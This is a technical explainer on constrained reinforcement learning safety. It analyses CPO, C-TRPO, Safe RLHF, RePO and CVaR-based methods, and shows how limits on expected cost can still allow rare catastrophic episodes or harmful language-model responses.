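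Because of these errors, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. They trained a second network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and added this probability to the cost. A step beside a danger zone might then have a cost of 0.6 even though no harm has occurred. The added term is never negative, so a policy that keeps its shaped cost within the limit also keeps its true cost within it. The shaped cost also rises gradually as the robot nears danger, which gives the algorithm more to learn from than a cost that stays at zero until the robot enters an unsafe state.

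### CPO's original experiments

The CPO paper tested two tasks, Circle and Gather, with three simulated bodies: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. It covered every combination except the humanoid in Gather. The table's second-to-last column is calculated from the two columns before it, assuming every episode runs to full length.

| Experiment | Budget | Steps per episode | Steps per batch | Episodes per batch | Training runs |
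|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | about 770–1,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 | about 3,300 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 | 200 | 10 |

CPO approximately enforced the constraint in all five experiments and followed the limit almost exactly in the two point-mass experiments. The constraints made a difference, because an unconstrained trust-region method exceeded the limits in these tasks.

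In four of the five experiments, the main curves show the shaped cost, which is what the algorithm constrained. Only Point-Gather, whose episodes were too short for shaping, shows the true cost. Achiam and colleagues separately compared the true cost with and without shaping. Shaping generally brought the true cost closer to compliance and made up for almost all of the approximation error, but CPO nearly satisfied the constraint even without it. The main curves are also averages over 5 or 10 training runs, so a run that stays below the budget can offset one that exceeds it.

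Even with these reservations, the results are far better than the worst case. In Humanoid-Circle, with a budget of 10, an ε_C of 0.1 would allow an overshoot of 563, much larger than any in the experiments.

### Safety Gym

CPO did worse two years later in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark, even though Achiam co-wrote both the CPO and Safety Gym papers. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cite the benchmark as evidence that CPO can fail to satisfy its constraints. They argue that uncertainty in the environment makes the cost estimates inaccurate, so the algorithm misidentifies which policies are within the budget.

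The batch sizes fit this explanation. Batches for Safety Gym's two simpler robots contained 30 episodes, each with a new random layout. The point-mass tasks, where CPO had followed its limit most closely, had hundreds or thousands of episodes per batch. An average of 3,300 episodes has about a tenth of the standard error of an average of 30, if individual episodes vary equally in both cases. The point mass is also easier to control than most robots, so batch size probably isn't the whole explanation.

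Constrained methods in general had trouble with Doggo, Safety Gym's four-legged robot. The technology site Packt Hub reported that standard reinforcement learning could teach it to walk, but the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe ways of walking.

Xuan and colleagues responded with a different recovery step. When a policy is over budget, their algorithm tries to reduce cost without reducing reward. If that is impossible, it tries to get back within budget with the least loss of reward. They also added a rule to stop the algorithm from switching back and forth between ordinary and recovery updates.

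### C-TRPO and cost regret

*Embedding Safety into RL* attributes CPO's overshoot to noisy estimates and to the shape of its update problem. The cost constraint doesn't affect updates until the policy is close to the limit. CPO can therefore move straight toward the limit without slowing down, cross it because of an estimation error, recover, and cross it again.

The paper's own method, C-TRPO, measures distance as the average KL divergence plus a barrier term, so policies with costs near the budget count as further away. For small changes, the barrier term is approximately βA²/(2m), where β is a weight, A is the predicted change in cost, and m is the margin left in the budget. The term is infinite for any step whose predicted cost exceeds the budget. As m shrinks, a given change in cost uses up more of the allowed distance δ, so the policy changes more slowly as it approaches the budget.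 If the policy goes over budget, C-TRPO continues its recovery steps until the estimated cost falls to 80% of the budget, whereas CPO resumes ordinary updates as soon as it can.

The paper compares safety during training by cost regret, which adds up the amounts by which successive policies exceed the budget. If the budget is 25 and three policies have expected costs of 30, 20 and 27, the cost regret is 5 + 0 + 2 = 7. The second policy's low cost does not offset the excess from the other two. It would under the cost rate, a measure used in Safety Gym and other benchmarks, which divides the total cost incurred in training by the number of steps.

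The experiments covered eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five training runs of 10 million steps for each method. Four are velocity tasks, which reward a robot for distance and penalize high speed, and the other four involve navigation. The table gives the cost regret for C-TRPO and three other methods. One of these, TRPO-Lagrangian, takes the same kind of trust-region step as CPO but handles cost with a Lagrangian weight.

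| Task | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 2,774 | 1,324 | 251 | 244 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 2,547 | 1,142 | 81 | 105 |
| HopperVelocity | 6,076 | 3,568 | 1,423 | 1,056 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 1,110 | 117 | 56 | 186 |
| RacecarCircle | 4,890 | 2,247 | 4,060 | 1,466 |
| PointGoal | 4,095 | 2,532 | 2,674 | 2,460 |
| PointPush | 2,828 | 2,701 | 1,825 | 2,626 |
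| CarButton | 10,343 | 6,067 | 7,334 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO had less cost regret than CPO in six of the eight tasks, but the confidence intervals were clearly separate in only the first three. The improvement was about 3% in PointGoal and PointPush. PCPO often matched or beat C-TRPO, but it earned much less reward in several tasks, while C-TRPO's rewards were close to CPO's.

The barrier itself seems to matter, because in an ablation C-TRPO without the prolonged recovery still had less cost regret overall than CPO with it. But adding noise to C-TRPO's cost predictions in AntVelocity increased its cost regret. C-TRPO's final policies in PointPush, PointGoal and CarButton had costs of 27.1, 29.6 and 36.8, all above the field's usual budget of 25.

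C-TRPO's theoretical bound is hardly better than CPO's. The formula for the slack is the same, except that it excludes the part of δ taken up by the barrier. When an update leaves the predicted cost unchanged, the barrier takes up none of δ, so the worst-case slack is as large as CPO's.

### What a loose bound is good for

The CPO theorem can still help in designing an algorithm, even if its worst-case number is useless. Before it, as Achiam and colleagues point out, the choice to limit average KL divergence was heuristic. The bound shows why a small step, measured by that divergence, keeps the surrogate close to the true cost. It also shows designers how to reduce the slack, since cutting δ to a quarter halves it if ε_C stays the same.

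The C-TRPO experiments support this defence. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both take trust-region steps and differ mainly in how they enforce the constraint. CPO had lower cost regret than TRPO-Lagrangian in all eight tasks, though only slightly lower in PointPush. Enforcing the predicted cost at each update seems to reduce violations during training, as the theory suggests.

But this defence makes CPO's safety record an empirical matter. We can expect a modest overshoot in Humanoid-Circle because someone measured the cost there, and an engineer with a new robot would have to measure it again. The bound also wouldn't help the engineer choose between CPO and C-TRPO, or between CPO and PCPO. CPO and C-TRPO have nearly the same worst-case guarantee, but in HalfCheetahVelocity CPO had more than ten times the cost regret of C-TRPO.

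## Can an agent that meets its cost budget still have a catastrophic episode?

Suppose CPO worked with no slack or estimation error, so that the warehouse robot averaged at most 25 steps per episode in danger zones. The robot could still spend an entire episode in a danger zone.

### Two policies with the same average

Two different policies for this robot can both meet the budget of 25 exactly. The steady policy spends 25 of its 1,000 steps in danger zones in every episode. The erratic policy stays out of danger zones in 39 episodes out of 40, but spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining episode in a danger zone. Its mean cost per episode is 1,000/40, which is also 25.

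Discounting doesn't distinguish the two policies. If the steady policy's 25 steps in a danger zone fall at random times, it has a 2.5% chance of being in one at each step of an episode, and so does the erratic policy. The two policies therefore have the same expected cost at every step, and the same J_C whatever the discount factor.

An algorithm that constrains J_C does not favor the steady policy over the erratic one. Tetteh and Fleming point out that both policies also have the same effect on the weight in a Lagrangian method, because the weight depends only on the mean cost. CPO's constraint does not distinguish between them either. If the erratic policy delivers slightly more boxes on average, it is the better policy under the constrained Markov decision process.

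A batch of 30 episodes has a 47% chance of containing no bad episode, in which case the erratic policy's measured average cost is zero. A single bad episode raises the batch average to 33, which is over budget. The same policy can therefore pass the algorithm's cost check after one batch and fail it after the next.

### What the average does imply about one episode

It would be an overstatement to conclude that a limit on expected cost implies nothing about single episodes. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality limits how often an expensive episode can occur. Write C for the total cost of an episode and K for any positive threshold. Then:

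**P(C ≥ K) ≤ E[C]/K ≤ d/K**

The proof takes one line. Episodes that cost at least K contribute at least K × P(C ≥ K) to the average, and the other episodes cannot contribute less than zero. With a budget of 25, this gives:

| Cost of the episode | Largest possible share of episodes |
|---|---|
| At least 50 | 50% |
| At least 100 | 25% |
| At least 250 | 10% |
| At least 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

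The erratic policy reaches the limit in the last row. In every other row, a policy whose episodes cost K with probability 25/K and zero otherwise also reaches the limit, so no tighter limits follow from the average cost alone.

More information can tighten these bounds a great deal. If an engineer also knew that episode costs had a standard deviation of 25, Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the mean, would show that 1,000-step violations occur in at most about one episode in 1,500. The erratic policy has a standard deviation of 156, for which the bound is again 2.5%.

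Some researchers use the inequality in the other direction, to turn a limit on probability into a limit on expected cost. Wachi and colleagues describe the case K = 1, where the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps in unsafe states. A designer who wants that probability to be at most one in 1,000 can therefore set a budget of 0.001 steps. This budget guarantees the requirement but can be much too strict. A robot that enters an unsafe state in one episode in 2,000, and stays there for 100 steps, meets the designer's requirement, yet its expected cost is 0.05 steps, which is 50 times the budget.

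All these figures are weaker under CPO's theorem, which limits expected cost only to d plus the slack. At γ = 0.995, an episode spent entirely in a danger zone has a discounted cost of 199. If the robot kept to a discounted budget of 5, at most 2.5% of its episodes could be spent this way. With an ε_C of only 0.01, the slack is 56, and up to 31% of episodes could be.

### Giving the catastrophe its own cost

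Defenders of expected-cost constraints can reply that the example uses the wrong cost function. If an episode costs 1 when a catastrophe occurs in it and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe, so a designer can limit that probability by setting a budget. For example, if more than 500 steps in a danger zone counts as a catastrophe, the erratic policy has an expected cost of 0.025 and the steady policy has an expected cost of 0, so a budget of 0.001 rules out the erratic policy.

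This reply is correct only if the cost is undiscounted. *e-COP* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) constrains such a cost over episodes of fixed length. With discounting at γ = 0.995, a budget of one in a million would allow a catastrophe at step 900 in about one episode in 11,000.

A larger problem is the slack, which does not shrink when the designer lowers the budget. At CPO's usual settings it is still 5,629 × ε_C. For the slack to be no more than one in a million, ε_C must be below 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. This means that in every state, the new policy's choice of action must change the discounted probability of catastrophe by no more than about one in 5.6 billion. When a robot is approaching a person and can still brake, its choice of whether to brake changes that probability by far more. If ε_C were 0.01, the trust region would need a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ to keep the slack to one in a million.

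Rare catastrophes, like the one-in-a-million action in the earlier example, are also missing from nearly all the training data. If a catastrophe happens in one episode in a million, only about one in 33,000 batches of 30 episodes contains one. In all the other batches, every recorded cost is zero, so the algorithm optimizes reward as if there were no constraint. Even a training run as long as those in the C-TRPO experiments, about 10,000 full episodes, would have only about a 1% chance of including a catastrophe.

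Assigning a cost to near misses, as in cost shaping, probably makes training safer, but the expected cost then no longer equals the probability of a catastrophe. To recover that probability, an engineer has to know how many near misses occur for each accident, and that ratio may change as the policy improves.

The indicator works well for more frequent failures. If a robot drops a box in one episode in 100, a batch of 3,300 episodes, the size used in CPO's Point-Gather experiment, contains about 33 drops. The algorithm can use them to estimate the probability of a drop and learn which actions raise it.

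### How many clean episodes are enough?

An operator might test the finished policy instead of relying on the theorem. If each episode independently has probability p of a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Observing n episodes without a catastrophe therefore supports an upper limit on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

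Tetteh and Fleming evaluate each policy for 100 episodes. That is a reasonable number for comparing average costs, but 100 episodes without a catastrophe would show only that the probability of one is below about 3%. To show that it is below one in a million, the operator would need about three million such episodes. At ten minutes per episode, one robot would take 57 years, and a fleet of 100 would take about seven months. If a single catastrophe occurred, the operator would need about 4.7 million episodes in total.

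The policy also has to stay the same throughout the test. After another training update, the clean record is from the old policy. CPO's theorem relates the new policy to the old one, so in principle the evidence could still apply, but preserving a limit of one in a million would require the impossibly small slack described above.

A simulator can produce three million episodes much faster, but the resulting limit applies to the simulator. It carries over to the warehouse only to the extent that the simulator reproduces whatever causes accidents there.

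### Language models and Safe RLHF

The same constraint now appears in the training of language models, where each episode starts with a prompt and ends when the response is complete. The model's actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

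In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model's output C is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

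Dai and colleagues first write down the goal they actually want, which is C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replace it with a constraint on the average. In the notation used so far:

**maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d**

The averages are over prompts and the model's responses. A designer can set d below zero to make harmful responses less likely. Safe RLHF enforces the constraint with a Lagrangian method, so it lacks even CPO's loose bound for each update.

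After three rounds of training, with new adversarial prompts added from the second round on, the share of harmful responses on an evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators. The rate in everyday use may be lower, because the evaluation set included many prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A rate of 2.45% is about one response in 41, almost exactly the rate at which the erratic robot has bad episodes.

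### When very safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Markov's inequality requires non-negative costs, like the warehouse robot's, but costs in Safe RLHF are often negative. Suppose 99 harmful responses each have a cost of 1 and one other response has a cost of −99. The average is zero, which meets a budget of zero even though 99% of the responses are harmful. If the cost model's output had a known minimum, we could add a constant to make every cost non-negative and then apply the inequality. With a minimum of −20 and an average of −10, for example, it would show that at most half the responses are harmful.

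*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". An overcautious refusal of one prompt can offset a dangerous answer to another. In the paper's example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model counts as safe even though the second response is harmful.

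The RePO method replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging, so harmless responses count as zero and can't offset harmful ones. An average of exactly zero would mean that the model gives harmful responses with probability zero, so requiring that average is in theory as strict as constraining every response. The training code sorts each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The weight on cost rises whenever unsafe responses appear and never falls, though it has an upper limit.

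Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches on two small language models. The table shows the average cost and the share of unsafe responses, both computed with Safe RLHF's published cost model.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% |
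| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% |

In the third row, the clearest case, the average cost is well below the limit of zero, yet almost a quarter of the responses are unsafe. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues began with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the expected-cost constraint did not improve its safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

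RePO's models still gave unsafe responses, and GPT-4, which judged responses to a different set of prompts, gave both methods much lower safety ratings. For Alpaca-7B, it rated 72% of RePO's responses as safe, against 51% for Safe RLHF. RePO also gives little weight to responses that are only slightly unsafe. A response with a cost of 0.1 counts as unsafe but adds almost nothing to the average of max(C, 0), so keeping that average low limits severe harm better than it limits the number of harmful responses.

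### Newer constraints for language models

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) deliberately constrains the average cost, arguing that constraining each response would make training brittle because the worst violation would dominate. Its rectified penalty averages the costs and then applies the maximum, so costs of −10 and 5 with a budget of zero give max(−2.5, 0) = 0. RePO applies the maximum to each cost before averaging, which gives a penalty of 2.5. The brittleness argument is somewhat persuasive against a strict worst-case constraint, since one mistake by the cost model could then control the whole update. It is less persuasive against RePO, which still averages over responses and only stops the harmless ones from cancelling the harmful ones.

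Another response is to compare whole distributions of cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) want a trained model to have a lower cost than its starting model at every quantile, so that its median response, its worst 10% and its worst 1% all improve. Their practical constraint is weaker because it adds up the improvements and ignores quantiles where the cost has risen. It therefore limits the overall risk only if no such increases remain at the end of training.

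The seven versions trained give different weights to different parts of the cost distribution. According to the cost model used in training, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe, while the seven versions ranged from 88% to 97%. Two did worse than Safe RLHF, including the one that weighted all quantiles equally, so comparing distributions is apparently not enough by itself. The version that constrained conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction of responses, did best. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's even though more of its responses were safe, so a developer choosing between the two by average cost would have picked the model with more unsafe responses.

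The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, and they tied on the rest. The CVaR version was also less helpful. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar change to ordinary RLHF, in which the model is trained for the average reward of its worst responses rather than of all its responses.

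Chittepu and co-authors earlier proposed HC-RLHF (2025), which requires high statistical confidence that the expected cost is within its limit. This addresses estimation error, but even if the expected cost were certain to be within the limit, a model could still behave like the erratic robot, because expected cost is an average.

Scale makes rare failures particularly hard to rule out for language models. Developers typically evaluate a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). By the rule of three, 1,000 harmless responses are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that upper limit, a billion queries a day would produce three million harmful responses.

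To get more information from each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that it produces a harmful response, even if that probability is tiny, rather than recording whether one response was harmful. They then fit a curve to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

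This method cleverly avoids the rule of three, but it replaces a statistical limit with an extrapolation. In tests with requests about dangerous substances, it underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the evaluators. It would be useful for deciding where to look for failures, but forecasts with errors this large can't certify that a model stays below one harmful response in a million.

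### Harms for which an average is the right limit

For some harms, the difference between the steady and erratic policies hardly matters. Suppose the cost measures wear on the robot's wheels, which adds up across episodes. After 4,000 episodes, the steady policy has accumulated a cost of exactly 100,000. The erratic policy's total has the same expected value and a standard deviation of about 10,000, so the operator would replace the wheels at about the same time under either policy. Limiting the average cost is enough for the maintenance budget, and limiting the cost of every episode would restrict the robot for no benefit.

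A limit on average energy use is enough if the concern is the electricity bill, but the operator needs a limit for each episode if the battery may run out halfway down an aisle. The choice between the two depends on what happens when a single episode exceeds the limit.

Even for collisions, limiting the average can be appropriate if every step in a danger zone carries the same small risk. With a risk of one in 100,000 per step, both policies would average one collision per 4,000 episodes, so the erratic robot's long stay in the aisle is no more dangerous overall than the steady robot's brief visits. This no longer holds if the risk per step rises during a long stay, perhaps because people start to squeeze past a robot blocking their way.

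An average is also a suitable measure of accumulated exposure, for example to noise, when the harm is proportional to the total dose and the same people receive it. A worker present for all 40 episodes receives a total dose of 1,000 under either policy. If 40 workers are present for one episode each, the steady policy gives each of them a dose of 25, while the erratic policy gives one of them all 1,000.

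## How costly are the worst episodes, and can they be limited directly?

The steady and erratic policies both average 25 steps per episode in danger zones, so they either both meet or both fail any limit on the average. A measure that covers only the highest-cost episodes shows the difference between them. The usual choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which researchers borrowed from financial risk management.

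### Conditional value at risk

CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α (alpha) of episodes. Let q(u) be the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. Then:

**CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × the integral of q(u) from u = 1 − α to u = 1**

In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10 × 100/100 = 10, which is within a budget of 25. For α = 0.1, q(u) is 100 between u = 0.9 and u = 1, so the integral is 10. CVaR, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, is therefore 10/0.1 = 100, four times the budget.

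The steady policy has a CVaR of 25 at α = 0.1, because all its episodes cost the same. The erratic policy has a CVaR of 250, because its 1,000-step disasters make up 2.5% of all episodes, a quarter of the worst tenth, and the other episodes in that tenth have zero cost.

CVaR is never lower than the mean. If costs are never negative, it is also never higher than the mean divided by α, since the worst fraction α of episodes cannot cost more in total than all episodes combined. A mean of 25 therefore allows a CVaR of up to 250 at α = 0.1, and the erratic policy reaches that maximum. To keep CVaR within 25 by limiting the mean alone, a designer would have to cut the budget to 2.5.

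A bound on CVaR also implies a chance constraint, which limits how often an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. If the CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes is at most 25, then at most 10% of episodes have a cost above 25. The reverse does not hold, because a chance constraint does not limit how far costs can exceed the threshold.

Many algorithms use an equivalent formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000:

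CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over η of η + E[ max(C − η, 0) ]/α

In the example, η = 40 gives 40 + (0.1 × 60)/0.1 = 100, and any other η between 0 and 100 gives the same answer. The formula expresses a measure of the tail as an ordinary expectation with one extra number, η, which an algorithm can adjust while it trains the policy.

### The tail in navigation tasks

Benchmarks normally report only the mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest costs. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the budget of 25. They did not test every algorithm on every task, and the number of training runs varied from one to four.

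| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR ÷ budget | Reward | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |
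| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |

The tail ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, and no policy was tail-safe. In eight of the nine rows, the policy also exceeded the budget on average, so it was bound to fail the tail test because CVaR cannot be lower than the mean. These rows are evidence that the algorithms did not enforce their constraint, which is a different problem from the one the erratic policy illustrates. With SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, for example, the 90% of episodes with the lowest costs still averaged about 40.

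Only the CPO row shows a policy that is safe on average and unsafe in the tail. Its worst tenth of episodes accounts for 13.9 of its mean cost of 19, and the remaining episodes average less than 6. CPO also earned only about a ninth as much reward as the three best algorithms, so it hardly performed the task.

A second experiment, which compared three methods on four navigation tasks, adds two more such cases. Only two of the twelve combinations met the mean budget, both on a task called PointPush1. One had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76, and the other had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. In both, nearly the whole mean came from the worst tenth of episodes, so the CVaR was about ten times the mean, which is the largest ratio possible. Neither policy earned any reward. All three navigation policies that met the mean budget therefore had a dangerous tail, but nobody would want to use any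 of them.

### Stricter constraints that failed

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on these navigation tasks:

- **Feasibility gating** trains a network to predict whether the robot will enter a violation later. The policy pursues reward in states that the network considers safe and minimizes the predicted violation elsewhere.
- **Budget as state** tells the agent what fraction of the episode's budget is left. Once the budget is gone, a penalty replaces the reward.
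- **A tail-driven Lagrangian** raises the weight on cost according to the tail of the ten latest training episodes instead of their mean. With ten episodes and α = 0.1, that tail is the single worst one.
- **A quantile critic** predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost for each state and action. The policy pays a penalty for the average of the highest ones.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only the last two kinds were tried, the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420. The archive holds 38 training runs, each with a single random seed, and 17 PointGoal1 policies went through the full 100-episode test. The search covered many settings but provides little evidence about any particular one.

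A robot that gives up on its task can still have high-cost episodes. In a related test on a PointGoal1 floor with only two hazards, one policy earned no reward and stayed within the budget in 94 of 100 episodes. Its CVaR was still 116, so the other six episodes must have cost at least 177 each on average. In the worst navigation episodes, cost built up over long stretches rather than in one burst. A robot that has learned to do very little may be safe in most layouts but stay in a hazard for hundreds of steps in a few, although the measurements do not establish that this happened.

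### Locomotion, where the tail was easier to control

The same researchers did much better on four locomotion tasks, in which each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. Their main method, OQ-SAC, trains several quantile critics and penalizes the average of the highest predicted quantiles. While collecting data, it also shifts its actions towards those that look promising under optimistic estimates from the critics.

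They compared it with two Lagrangian methods and with worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an earlier CVaR method. Each cell gives the CVaR of the worst 10%, with the reward in brackets. Bold marks methods that were tail-safe in every training run.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | **0** (2,868) | 597 (3,255) | 581 (3,146) | **0** (2,756) |
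| Hopper | **1.0** (877) | 97 (1,164) | 18 (517) | 180 (1,016) |
| Ant | **0.9** (2,656) | **6.1** (2,909) | 15 (171) | **4.5** (−683) |
| Walker2d | 10.7 (1,617) | **6.8** (1,273) | 54 (551) | 34 (481) |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run except one of its five on Walker2d, which had a CVaR of 28.3. However, this does not show that the tail needs its own constraint, because a variant that penalized the mean predicted cost was also tail-safe in every HalfCheetah and Hopper run. On Hopper, that variant earned more reward than the full method.

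Ordinary Lagrangian methods could also be made tail-safe by training them with a budget of 5 or 10 and testing them against 25. With these tighter budgets, SAC-Lagrangian passed on both HalfCheetah and Hopper, and PPO-Lagrangian passed on Hopper. These were single runs, but they fit the arithmetic above, since a low enough mean cost rules out a high-cost tail.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the cost of the worst episodes can be controlled when a policy can reliably be both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC earned high rewards on HalfCheetah and Walker2d while staying within the budget in all test episodes on the first and 99.5% on the second. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward, and on PointButton1 only 7% of episodes were safe. One plausible reason is that a running robot can obey a speed limit by slowing down slightly, whereas a robot on a crowded floor may have to pass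 close to hazards to reach its goal.

The evidence for this explanation is limited, as they acknowledge. The tail was controllable in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, so any other difference between the two groups could be responsible. They tried to separate the factors by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27 while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. But each setting had only one training run, the result for two hazards broke the pattern, and no setting was tail-safe. Most of the other results come from three runs, and each CVaR estimate comes from ten episodes.

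### Estimating the tail from a mean and a variance

CPO can predict a new policy's expected cost from old data because an expected total is a sum of contributions from single steps. CVaR is not, so CPO's derivation does not carry over directly. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, got around this by assuming that an episode's discounted cost follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean and standard deviation then determine the whole tail:

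**CVaR_α(C) = mean + k_α × standard deviation**

The factor k_α depends only on α and is about 1.75 for the worst 10%. Calculating the standard deviation requires the expected *square* of the cost, for which Kim and Oh derived a surrogate similar to CPO's surrogate for the mean. They combined the two surrogates into an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR.

The bound includes an error term that grows with the largest difference between the old and new policies in any state. TRC leaves this term out of the constraint, because including it would force very small steps, and relies on a trust region to keep it small. If no policy in the trust region meets the approximate CVaR limit, TRC lowers the approximate CVaR as far as it can. The TRC paper reports that the method met its constraints in every experiment and performed 1.93 times as well as the baselines, in navigation tasks with several simulated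 robots and in sim-to-real tests with a wheeled Jackal robot.

WCSAC, which Qisong Yang and three co-authors published in 2021, uses the same Gaussian formula without a trust region. Its critic predicts the mean and variance of the future cost for each state and action. The method computes CVaR from these predictions and penalizes it with a Lagrangian weight. Like other Lagrangian methods, it provides no bound for a single update, and Kim and Oh warn that oscillating weights can make training unstable.

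WCSAC's mixed results in the locomotion table come from Tetteh and Fleming's own implementation, which uses a fixed weight on cost, so the original might do better. They also point out that a critic's CVaR differs from the quantity they test because it covers only the discounted cost still to come from one state and action.

Under the Gaussian assumption, the formula can seriously underestimate the cost of rare disasters. The policy with 90 episodes of zero cost and 10 of cost 100 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The formula gives a CVaR of about 63 for this policy, but the true value is 100. For the worst 1% of the erratic policy's episodes, it gives about 440 instead of 1,000.

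Tangri and Calliess measured how inaccurate a bell curve can be in estimating how often trained policies exceed the cost limit. In two of their tasks, a bell curve with the measured mean and variance would put the chance at around one in a billion and one in ten million, respectively. The true rates were about two million and thirty thousand times higher.

### A limit that holds for any distribution

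Tangri and Calliess avoid the Gaussian assumption with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. Their algorithm, Canary, aims to keep the probability of exceeding a cost limit ℓ below a threshold ε. If the mean μ is below ℓ and σ is the standard deviation, the inequality gives:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

Requiring the right side to be at most ε and rearranging gives the constraint that Canary uses:

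**μ + σ √((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ ℓ**

For ε = 0.1 the square root is 3, so the limit must be at least three standard deviations above the mean. For ε = 0.02 it must be at least seven above, whereas about two would be enough if costs were Gaussian. The left side is also the highest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and variance could have. For the policy with 10 high-cost episodes in 100, it equals 10 + 3 × 30 = 100. This matches the true CVaR because the worst case is a distribution with only two possible costs.

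Canary also uses the expected square of an episode's cost, which it builds up step by step from a running total. If an episode has cost y so far and the next step costs c, the square rises from y² to (y + c)², an increase of c² + 2yc. Canary adds the running total to the state and treats this increase as the step's cost. With discounting, each step also carries its discount weight. The trust-region argument then applies again, and Tangri and Calliess prove a limit on how far an update can violate the new constraint.

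That limit contains CPO's factor √(2δ) γ/(1 − γ)² multiplied by terms that grow as ε shrinks, so it is likely to be even looser than CPO's. The experiments used undiscounted costs, for which γ is 1 and the factor is infinite, so the theorem cannot explain their results.

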